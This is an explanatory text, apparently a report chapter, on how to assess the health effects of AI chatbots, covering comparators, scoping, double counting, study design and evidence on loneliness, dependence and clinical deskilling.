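An effect can shrink at every link in a causal chain. Some of the Boston team also worked on *A Health Impact Assessment of a Proposed Bill to Decrease Speed Limits* (James, Ito and colleagues, 2014), which examined a plan to lower the limit on local roads in Massachusetts from 30 to 25 miles per hour. Earlier research suggested that drivers would slow by only 1.8 miles per hour on clear roads. The planners' model put the average reduction at 0.67 miles per hour after allowing for congestion, when the limit hardly matters. The predicted benefit was still large, at around 18 fewer deaths and 1,200 fewer serious injuries a year, and it outweighed the added congestion and slightly dirtier air.

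The same caution applies to a chatbot. An hour of conversation with it may replace only ten minutes of human company, and losing those ten minutes may make only a few people lonelier. The evaluator should therefore look for evidence on how much human company the chatbot replaces and how much that loss increases loneliness.

### Choosing the comparator

Medical advice from a chatbot, like the widower's evening chats, can look helpful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms for which they should see a doctor the same day. The numbers in the table are invented.

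| Source of advice | People who see a doctor that day | Effect of using the new chatbot instead |
|---|---|---|
| New chatbot | 800 | – |
| Older version of the chatbot | 820 | 20 fewer |
| Search engine | 700 | 100 more |
| Nurse on a telephone line | 900 | 100 fewer |
| No advice | 600 | 200 more |

All four comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to replace the older version needs the first comparison, which shows that the update makes things slightly worse. A health service that wants to close its telephone line needs the comparison with the nurse. The National Research Council recommends assessing every alternative the decision-maker is considering.

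A regulator deciding whether to allow the chatbot at all needs to know what its users would do without it, and different users will usually do different things. If 600 of the 1,000 would have used a search engine, 300 would have asked nobody and 100 would have called a nurse, about 690 would have seen a doctor that day, so the chatbot sends 110 more people to a doctor in time. If 700 would have called a nurse, 200 would have searched and 100 would have asked nobody, 830 would have seen a doctor that day, so the chatbot sends 30 fewer. A survey of what people did before the chatbot could therefore affect the result more than another test of the chatbot's answers.

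"No AI" is often an unrealistic baseline for judging one company's decision, because a person who cannot use one chatbot can usually use another. This baseline is more useful for estimating the technology's total effect.

### Affected groups and time horizon

The two mixtures could also describe two groups of users. People who cannot easily reach a nurse would gain from the chatbot while people with good health care would lose, and the average across both groups could be near zero. The National Research Council recommends describing harms and benefits separately because a combined figure can hide who is harmed and who benefits.

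For a general-purpose chatbot, the evaluator would probably want separate estimates for children, people who live alone, people with a mental illness, trainees, and people who struggle to get medical care. Heavy users also need their own estimate. Some affected people never use the product, such as a user's friend who gets fewer calls or a patient whose doctor has lost a skill. Talking to members of these groups during scoping can reveal pathways that experts would miss. The Boston team had no time for such meetings and did not analyze how the health effects would be distributed.

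The time horizon has to suit the pathway from AI use to harm. Bad advice about chest pain can cause harm within hours, loneliness may take months to develop, a trainee's missing skill may matter only years later, and heart disease from inactivity can take decades. A one-year horizon would miss nearly all of the heart disease. But a forecast of chatbot use over 20 years would be little better than a guess, because developers replace their models every few months.

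One solution is to count the people who use the chatbot during a single year, then estimate the consequences of that year's use over the next 20 years. This includes diseases that develop slowly without having to predict which products people will use in the 2040s.

### Rules for keeping a pathway

The National Research Council describes scoping as a wide search followed by a narrow selection. The team lists every effect that might be important and then keeps the most important and best supported. Its criteria suggest five questions for each pathway:

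- Is there a plausible mechanism, with each link from feature to outcome spelled out?
- How many people would be exposed?
- How severe could the outcome be for one of them?
- Could a person recover, or the developer undo the effect, once someone noticed it?
- Could better evidence change somebody's decision?

Assessors can drop any pathway that lacks a plausible mechanism. For the rest, they need to judge the number of people affected and the severity together, because a mild effect on 50 million people and a fatal one on a few hundred may both warrant assessment. The Council also counts the potential for irreversible or catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, as a reason to assess a proposal. Slow recovery is another reason to keep a pathway, because removing a feature, which a developer can do in a day, does not give a 30-year-old the training she missed at 20.

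These questions rule out many candidate harms. Eye strain from reading a chatbot's answers has a plausible mechanism, and millions of people are exposed, but if they would otherwise have read search results on the same screen, there is little difference to measure. Users may also start to write like the chatbot, but this has no obvious effect on health. The evaluator can drop both and record why.

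The last question is mostly about where to spend effort. Woodcock (2025), in *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment of Environmental Exposures Linked to Urban Transport*, recommends value-of-information methods, which identify the new data that would most efficiently reduce uncertainty in the final result. An optional break reminder costs almost nothing, so if a developer will add one whatever the evidence shows, an expensive study of it can wait. A study that could determine whether children get the chatbot's memory feature should come first.

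This question is also the easiest to abuse. A company that has already made up its mind could exclude every awkward pathway by saying that no evidence would change its decision. The evaluator should therefore consider decisions by regulators, schools, doctors and users as well. The Council also advises including issues that worry the public, even if the evidence seems unlikely to support those worries, since an open analysis may reassure people.

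Benefits have to pass the same tests as harms. If an assessment includes a speculative link between chatbots and depression, it should also include an equally speculative link between chatbots and relief from depression. An evaluator who requires a randomized trial for one but accepts a hunch for the other has largely decided the result in advance.

### Counting a harm twice, or not at all

Suppose the chatbot makes 10,000 people lonely who would not have been lonely under the comparator, and the loneliness makes 2,000 of them depressed. Adding the cases of loneliness and depression gives 12,000 harms, although only 10,000 people were harmed. If the severity score for depression already accounts for withdrawal from other people, adding a full score for loneliness also counts some of the same suffering twice. A safer method is to count 8,000 people as lonely but not depressed and 2,000 as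 depressed, and to add something for loneliness in the second group only if the depression score leaves it out.

When a chatbot causes the same illness in two ways, the cases from each add up. If it makes 2,000 people depressed through loneliness and another 500 through lost sleep, the total is 2,500. But a trial that compared depression in people with and without the chatbot would already count both groups. An evaluator who added the 2,000 loneliness cases to the trial's 2,500 would count those 2,000 twice.

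The Boston team faced a similar problem. For the first plan, it predicted 70 new cases of obesity a year as well as the nine deaths from less walking, but it put a price only on the deaths. This avoided counting the cost twice when someone's obesity was fatal, but also left out the cost of living with obesity.

The opposite error is to drop a pathway because no data exist. Leaving an effect out of a total has the same result as counting it as zero. James and colleagues identified mental health and social equity as concerns in Boston but did not quantify them, and stressed that this did not make them less important. Anyone who read only the $272.1 million figure would still have missed them. In the speed-limit assessment, James and colleagues kept two pathways that they could not quantify, one through walkers' and cyclists' sense of safety and one through property values, and estimated the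 likely direction and rough size of each.

An evaluator can do the same for a chatbot by listing the pathway, its likely direction, the number of people exposed and the data needed to settle the matter. A break-even calculation can then show whether the gap is serious, without requiring a guess at the true effect. If the measured pathways suggest that the chatbot prevents 2,000 hospital admissions a year among its 100 million users, an unmeasured harm would cancel that benefit by causing one admission a year for every 50,000 users. If an effect of that size is plausible, the evaluator cannot yet say that the chatbot reduces admissions.

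### Criticisms of health impact assessment

The most damaging criticism of health impact assessments (HIAs) is that hardly anyone checks their predictions. Practitioners in the United States had completed or begun more than 390 HIAs by early 2016, according to *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments*. Yet in 2011 the National Research Council had found no American HIA that included a study of what happened to people's health afterwards. *Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) found no study that compared an HIA's predictions with the observed results.

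Green and colleagues made such a comparison for two assessments of the 2020 lockdowns in Scotland and Wales. Members of the team had worked on both assessments. Nearly all the predicted effects occurred in the expected direction. This is encouraging, especially as the Scottish assessors took only a week, but the test was fairly easy. Few people would have doubted that closing workplaces would reduce incomes, and the team did not check whether the assessors had judged severity correctly.

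Correctly predicting the direction of an effect can also leave the overall outcome unclear. The Scottish assessors predicted that homeless people would suffer from disrupted services, while the Welsh assessors predicted that they would benefit from emergency shelter. Green and colleagues marked both predictions as confirmed. Both can be true, but a minister could not tell from them whether homeless people ended up better or worse off.

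Practitioners reply that decisions have deadlines, and that ignoring health can do harm too. The National Research Council considers certainty about predictions an impractical standard. That is a fair defense of making predictions, but it gives no reason to trust a particular one. When an HIA changes a decision, its predictions can also become impossible to check. Boston adopted neither of the original plans, so nobody will know whether the first would have caused ten deaths a year. A chatbot developer can check its predictions more easily, because it can release a feature to some users before others and monitor both groups.

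Critics also object that the numbers are weak. Many pathways have no usable estimates, and the estimates that do exist may look more exact than they are, as with Boston's 0.79 deaths from crashes. The Council responds by quantifying effects where the data allow, describing the rest in words, and reporting each effect separately even when there is a combined total. This is honest, but it leaves much of the weighing to readers, so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same list of effects.

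Sponsors can influence the work as well. The Council warns that an assessor paid by a developer may feel pressure to play down harms, and cites research in which drug studies were more likely to favor a company that had sponsored them. Charities and government agencies have preferred outcomes too. *Working the System*, an analysis of British American Tobacco's internal documents, argues that public health experts should reconsider their support for impact assessment, given how well large companies can shape both the procedure and the science behind it.

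The usual remedies are independent review, public funding, a clear separation between assessing a proposal and campaigning about it, and publication. Publication is far from routine, since the Council found few public examples of HIAs led or commissioned by private companies. The problem would be acute for chatbots because the developer holds most of the data on how people use them. Publishing the scoping plan before the results would help, because outsiders could see which pathways the developer had dropped and object while there was still time to restore them.

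## Measuring dependence and loneliness caused by AI use

After deciding to assess loneliness and dependence, an evaluator has to estimate how much of each the chatbot causes. A good survey can establish who uses the chatbot and how lonely they are. It is much harder to establish how lonely they would have been without it, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the chatbot over the same period. They have to compare different people, or the same people at different times, and their results are only as reliable as that comparison.

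### Who is exposed, and to what

Parikh and colleagues propose five dimensions for measuring personal exposure. The questions in the table apply them to a study of loneliness.

| Dimension | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Access | Does the person have a device, a connection and the skill to use a chatbot? |
| Tool portfolio | Which AI systems do they use, and through which apps? |
| Intensity | How often and for how long, and is the amount rising? |
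| Purpose | Do they want help with work, health advice, entertainment or company? |
| Dependency | How much do they rely on it, and how acceptable is that among people they know? |

"Dependency" here means reliance in general, which is broader than dependence.

Parikh and colleagues would measure ambient exposure by recording conditions that no single user controls, such as the law, the platform's safety filters and how often the developer updates the model.

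Developers have far more data on chatbot use than anyone else. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) used software to search over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. But such datasets include only users, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. A company also can't use its own logs to track people who switch to a competitor, so a user who appears to have quit may be talking to a chatbot as much as ever.

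A survey of the general population includes people whom the logs leave out. Parikh and colleagues analyzed a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults and found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 20% of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. Surveys are less reliable for measuring the amount of use, because people misjudge how much time they spend online. The best source would be a representative survey whose participants also agree to share their logs, but Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

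### Why heavy users may be lonelier anyway

Even with perfect data on exposure, comparing heavy and light users can give a badly wrong estimate of how much loneliness a chatbot causes. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, for company, and so do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 are lonely, or 56%. Of the remaining 820 people, 100 are lonely, or 12%. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely.

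People choose how much they use chatbots, for reasons that may also affect how lonely they are. This *self-selection* can hide a harm as easily as it can create the appearance of one. If people with busy jobs and many friends use a chatbot most, it could make all of them a little lonelier and they might still be less lonely than non-users. Comparing people who started out equally lonely helps, but a man whose marriage ends halfway through the study may become lonelier and use the chatbot more because of the breakup.

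Two problems remain even if a researcher randomly assigns people to use AI. Most statistical methods assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, and that everyone treated receives the same treatment. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both assumptions. If a trial persuades a student to stop asking a chatbot for help, she may ask her roommate instead, and he may become less lonely too. The trial will then underestimate the effect if the roommate is in the comparison group, and nobody will count his benefit if he is not in the trial.

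A chatbot also adapts to each user, so two people who "use ChatGPT daily" may have different experiences. Developers change the model while a study is running, so a year-long study may begin with one version and end with another that is warmer, more cautious or better at remembering past conversations. Its result will be an average over all the versions used. Researchers can at least record which version each participant had and when.

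### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

To show how an epidemiologist might deal with these problems, Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. It would follow people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. Over 12 months, researchers would measure chatbot use with questionnaires and device logs. They would count a new case when a teenager scored at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents, or received a clinical diagnosis.

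The researchers would also record baseline mental health, family income and social position, social media use, and relationships with other teenagers, since each could influence both chatbot use and depression. Friendships are especially hard to account for. Suppose a girl falls out with her friends in March, talks to a chatbot more in April, and by May has stopped trying to make new friends. If the researchers ignore the quarrel, they will blame the chatbot for loneliness that was already there. But if they compare her only with teenagers who had equally few friends in May, they will miss any harm the chatbot did by keeping her from making new ones.

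Ordinary regression does not handle this well, because friendship is both a cause of chatbot use and a result of it. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend methods designed for exposures that change over time. One of them, the marginal structural model, gives more weight to participants whose chatbot use was unusual given their history. In the reweighted group, past friendships no longer predict chatbot use, so researchers can compare levels of use without holding later friendships fixed. This works only if they have measured the important reasons for using a chatbot, such as being bullied.

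Evaluators also need to define a case carefully. If a chatbot persuades depressed teenagers to see a doctor, diagnoses will rise even though depression has not. Giving everyone the PHQ-A questionnaire at the same intervals avoids that error, so evaluators should probably report its results separately from diagnoses. Excluding teenagers with a past diagnosis makes new cases easier to identify, but it misses relapses among teenagers who may be the most vulnerable.

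### What experiments have found

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who gets the treatment, but it doesn't guarantee a useful comparator. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They assigned all 981 participants to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

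The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). The researchers could easily have missed a smaller effect. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier. An early version of the paper reported that participants were less lonely on average by the end, but Fang and colleagues acknowledged that other factors, such as the time of year, could explain the change.

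Many people remember this trial for finding that participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Although the trial randomly assigned whether participants heard an engaging voice, they chose how long to keep talking, so this finding is a correlation and may reflect self-selection. The trial also used models from 2024, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, while a control group played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire for contact with other people after one and two weeks. This could be a benefit if it led them to contact friends, or a harm if the conversations left them wanting company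 they did not have.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI companion over seven days became less lonely compared with a control group. Those who sent more messages had a larger reduction in loneliness, the opposite of the pattern in the OpenAI and MIT trial. This result was exploratory and only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and users again chose how much to write. Still, it is a reason not to assume that heavier use always goes with more loneliness.

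### Paying people to stop using AI

Experiments that introduce people to a chatbot become harder to run as more people already use one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid existing users to stop. Their 625 American participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

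Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.03). That would move someone at the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Some participants said they had asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. There was no significant effect on mood, broader psychological well-being or working time.

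A shift this small could still matter in a large population. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are lonely, loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and everyone's score falls by 0.10 standard deviations. The lonely share then falls to about 17.3%, which is 2.7 million fewer lonely people among 100 million users. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the same calculation gives a reduction of anywhere from 0.3 million to 4.8 million people. An evaluator would have to use that whole range when converting the effect to healthy years lost.

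Even this range looks too narrow, partly because people left the two groups at different rates. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn far more by staying. If people in the one-day group who were becoming less lonely were too busy to answer, the longer break would look better than it was, though the bias could also run the other way. Zhao and colleagues used methods that allow for missing answers, but these methods depend on assumptions about the people who left.

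The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan to compare the first and last surveys, and included all the surveys in between. They report that a version of the original analysis gave effects of similar size and direction. Loneliness was one of two outcomes they tested individually without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the exact p-value, 0.028, would narrowly miss it.

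Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group still reported being less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported using AI much less than the other group, but the researchers found no significant difference in use among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. The records cover fewer people, so the self-reports of use could still be accurate, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the self-reports of loneliness, which can't be checked against usage records.

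Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment doesn't show how a break would affect people who would refuse that offer, who might need AI for work or be dependent on it. It also measured only the effects of a short break while everyone else kept using AI. If a participant's friends had stopped too, they might have had more time for him, or asked him for more favors.

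### What studies of existing users have found

Studies that follow people in their ordinary lives can last longer than most experiments, but self-selection is a much greater concern. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to well-being than how much they used it. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use.

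虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, gives more figures. Anthropic scored how deliberately people used AI and how well they could control their use. This score correlated most strongly with self-knowledge (0.36), one of the four measures of well-being. Time spent, active days and the number of conversations had no clear relation to well-being. Participants' relationships did not change significantly over the six months, although 7% had turned to AI instead of asking another person for help. Their sense of being capable fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12, the only significant decline among the four measures.

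A correlation of 0.36 means that differences in deliberate use statistically account for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge. Deliberate use may improve someone's life, or people whose lives are in order may find it easier to control how they use anything. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users, so it cannot tell whether the small drop in capability would have happened without Claude. The finding about time spent is convenient for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but the deactivation experiment gives it some support. The benefit of the break was no larger for people who had used AI more each day, though it was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

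The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters and other personas. It surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, and the researchers attribute the link mainly to less time with other people.

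The estimated effect of AI use on well-being through reduced in-person time with people is small. At the second survey, a user whose interaction was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. Once the researchers accounted for this path, the remaining link between engagement and well-being was not statistically significant.

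Zhang and colleagues measured time in person only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being. Their data therefore can't show whether talking to a chatbot led people to see fewer friends or losing touch with friends led them to the chatbot. Nearly 63% of participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website the researchers recruited from. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured differences may remain.

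The table compares the studies by design. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

| Study | Comparison | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to different kinds of chatbot conversation | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant effects |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random assignment to 14 days or 1 day without AI | 625 | 2 weeks, then a follow-up | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower; no significant change in mood |
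| Anthropic | Claude users with different habits | 2,192, then 624 | 6 months | Manner of use mattered more than amount |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users with different levels of engagement | 1,182, then 439 | 12 months | Well-being about 0.02 SD lower through less time with people |

These results conflict less than they may seem to, because the studies compared AI use with different alternatives. Ten minutes with a companion chatbot may be better than doing nothing but no better than a word game, while months of asking ChatGPT practical questions may replace small conversations with colleagues. A chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term but increase it over a year. No study has yet followed randomly assigned groups long enough to test this, so an evaluator should for now treat a small increase in loneliness as plausible, no effect as possible, and a benefit for some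 users as likely.

### Measuring dependence instead of hours

Researchers use questionnaires to measure dependence because time spent with a chatbot doesn't show whether a person finds it hard to cut down or whether other parts of life suffer. According to the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, studies often describe chatbot dependence in terms borrowed from addiction. These include *salience* (the chatbot dominates a person's thoughts or day), *tolerance* (they need more of it for the same effect) and *withdrawal* (they feel distress without it). Some researchers adapt questionnaires about gaming or social media, or the criteria for behavioral addictions in the DSM-5, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, although chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis.

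Borrowed questions can mislead when applied to a tool that people need for work. A programmer with a deadline that evening may well say that she feels uneasy when the chatbot is unavailable, just as she would if she lost electricity. A lonely man who gives the same answer because he has nobody else to talk to has a different problem. A questionnaire that adds up the answers without measuring harm to the rest of their lives may give both people the same score.

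Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, argues that labels such as reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes. Yan rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of the 22 empirical studies and moderate in the other six. Yan selected and rated the studies alone and did not keep complete search records, so others cannot fully repeat the review.

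The evidence is too weak to show how many people are dependent, so an evaluator cannot report the share of users above a cutoff on one of these scales as the share who are addicted. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 150 spend more than three hours a day with a chatbot, 60 have tried to cut down and failed, and 15 of those 60 have also lost sleep, work or relationships because of it. Only the 15 meet both parts of the definition. Counting the heavy users would give a number ten times as high, and might still miss someone who spends only an hour a day but cannot give it up.

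Behavior can supplement what people report. In Anthropic's March survey, according to 虎嗅网, 69% of people said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to. In the deactivation experiment, one group had an $80 incentive to go without it for fourteen days. Among those who finished the study, 81% complied fully. The other 19% may have found it hard to stop, or may just have needed AI for a task such as finishing a report, so researchers would need to ask them why.

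Tests of a chatbot's own messages, such as OpenAI's emotional reliance score, cannot provide any of this. An evaluator also needs to estimate what dependent users would have done without the chatbot. Some of the 15 might have spent their nights on video games instead, so the additional harm to their lives could be smaller than the count suggests, even though their dependence on the chatbot is real.

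### How many people a study needs

Even a perfect measure of dependence or depression will not help if the study is too small. Suppose that 5.0% of people become depressed over a year without a chatbot and 5.1% with it. Among 100 million users, that difference is 100,000 additional cases. A researcher wants a randomized trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% *power*) at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

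n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.050 and 0.051, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0484) ÷ 0.000001, or about 750,000 people per group and 1.5 million in total. Halving the difference between the rates would roughly quadruple the number of participants needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

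In a trial the size of the deactivation experiment, with a little over 300 people in each group, a 5% rate of depression would mean about 16 cases per group. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to about 11%. If such a trial found no significant difference, a developer could not reasonably claim that its chatbot does not cause depression.

Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.10. Given the precision of their estimate, a result had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, only about one in five such experiments would produce a significant result, and nearly all of those would exaggerate the effect. An evaluator should therefore want the experiment repeated before relying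 on the 0.10 estimate.

A study needs fewer people if it compares full depression scores instead of counting cases, because the scores use information from everyone. If scores follow a bell curve and the chatbot shifts everyone equally, a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% corresponds to a shift of about 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 170,000 people per group, or about 86,000 if researchers also measure everyone's depression beforehand and the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7. But if the chatbot badly harms a few people and slightly cheers up the rest, the average score might not change at all.

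A larger sample does not correct bias. A slight tendency for depressed people to drop out of one group can create an apparent difference of a tenth of a percentage point, or double or erase a real difference of that size in the results. With 1.5 million participants, the trial's estimate would then be precise but wrong.

### Natural experiments and staggered releases

In a *natural experiment*, an event outside the participants' control changes their exposure. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new government regulations and changes to a platform's safety filters. If a country limited how long people could talk to companion chatbots each day, for example, researchers could compare loneliness before and after the limit. They would also need a similar population that the limit did not affect, since loneliness might have changed anyway.

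Developers can create a better comparison by releasing a feature in stages. For example, a company could give its chatbot long-term memory in half of its regions in January and in the rest a year later.

| Regions | Lonely before January | Lonely a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from January | 20.0% | 20.6% | +0.6 points |
| Memory a year later | 21.0% | 21.2% | +0.2 points |

Loneliness rose by 0.4 points more in the regions with memory than in those without it. The later figures alone would suggest that memory reduces loneliness, because the regions with it are less lonely, but they were less lonely to begin with. Researchers call this comparison of changes *difference in differences*. It gives the effect of the feature only if loneliness would otherwise have changed equally in both sets of regions. That may not hold if the company chose the early regions because business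 was booming there. Choosing them at random makes the assumption much safer.

Releasing the feature by region or school rather than by person also captures some of the effects that spread between people. If students talk less to one another because half of them have a new study companion, a comparison between whole schools will include the loss to the other half. But the study has to be larger, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. With 1,000 students per school and only 1% of the variation in depression lying between schools, a trial needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns individuals, so the 750,000 per group would become more than 8 million.

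Few organizations other than the developers could run a study of that size. Developers already test new models on part of their traffic, as OpenAI did before its August release, but those tests checked the chatbot's responses. A developer could instead withhold a new feature from a random 1% of its users for a year and survey them and an equally large group who have it. For a service with a billion users, each group would contain 10 million people, enough to detect the rise from 5.0% to 5.1% even if only one in 13 answered. Such a study would estimate the effect of the feature, not of the whole chatbot. If the feature turned out to relieve loneliness, 10 million people would have gone without it for a year.

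## Measuring lost skill and its consequences

Evaluators can measure a skill more directly than loneliness, by giving people a task and scoring the result. But the meaning of the score depends on whether people had AI during the test and whether they already had the skill when they began using AI.

| Quantity | Whom to test, and how | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | Anyone, doing the task with AI available | Similar people doing the task without AI |
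| Performance when AI is removed | People who already had the skill, working without AI after a period of regular use | Their own earlier unaided score, and similar people who never used the AI |
| Skill never acquired | Learners, working without AI after the time in which they would normally have learned | Similar learners who studied without AI |

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes Y for the work a person produces with AI, K₀ for what the person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ for what they can do unaided later. The change in unaided ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

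Suppose a doctor's unaided score falls 6 points, from 80 to 74, after a year with AI, while colleagues without AI stay at 80. Now suppose a student who studies with AI improves from 40 to 60, but would have reached 70 without it. Testing her before and after would show that she improved but miss the 10 points she never gained. To find that gap, the evaluator has to compare her ΔK with that of similar students who studied without AI.

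Y may not reflect either loss. Fan points out that developers' usage records cover millions of conversations but do not measure what users can do alone. ImpactBench's low scores for learning support do not fill this gap, because they measure how chatbots behave.

A lost skill counts as a harm only if people still need or value it. They may need it to work without AI, to check AI's answers, or to learn something harder, and some people value an ability, such as writing a good letter, for its own sake. The evaluator should also count what people learn instead. A programmer who stops memorizing commands may spend the time learning to design better systems, and a test of the commands alone would not measure that gain.

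### Fewer adenomas found without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) measured this rate at four Polish clinics, which introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the system on some dates and not on others, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

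The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four clinics. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

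Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grow used to AI become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science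 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Two other details add to the doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Deskilling could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, but so could a change in the patients. The six-point fall was also much larger among the five women (15.1 points) than among the 14 men (2.9 points, not statistically significant). By a rough calculation, the women account for about two-thirds of the total. They had started with an unusually high rate of 37.5%, and such rates tend to drift back toward the average even without deskilling. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it is weak evidence for a loss of exactly six points.

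### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial tested whether a loss of skill persists after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

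| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate.

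Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That is plausible, but the trial did not test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it can't show whether their skill faded and came back or never faded at all. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. The two studies also used different measures. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimeters would not pick up the same problem.

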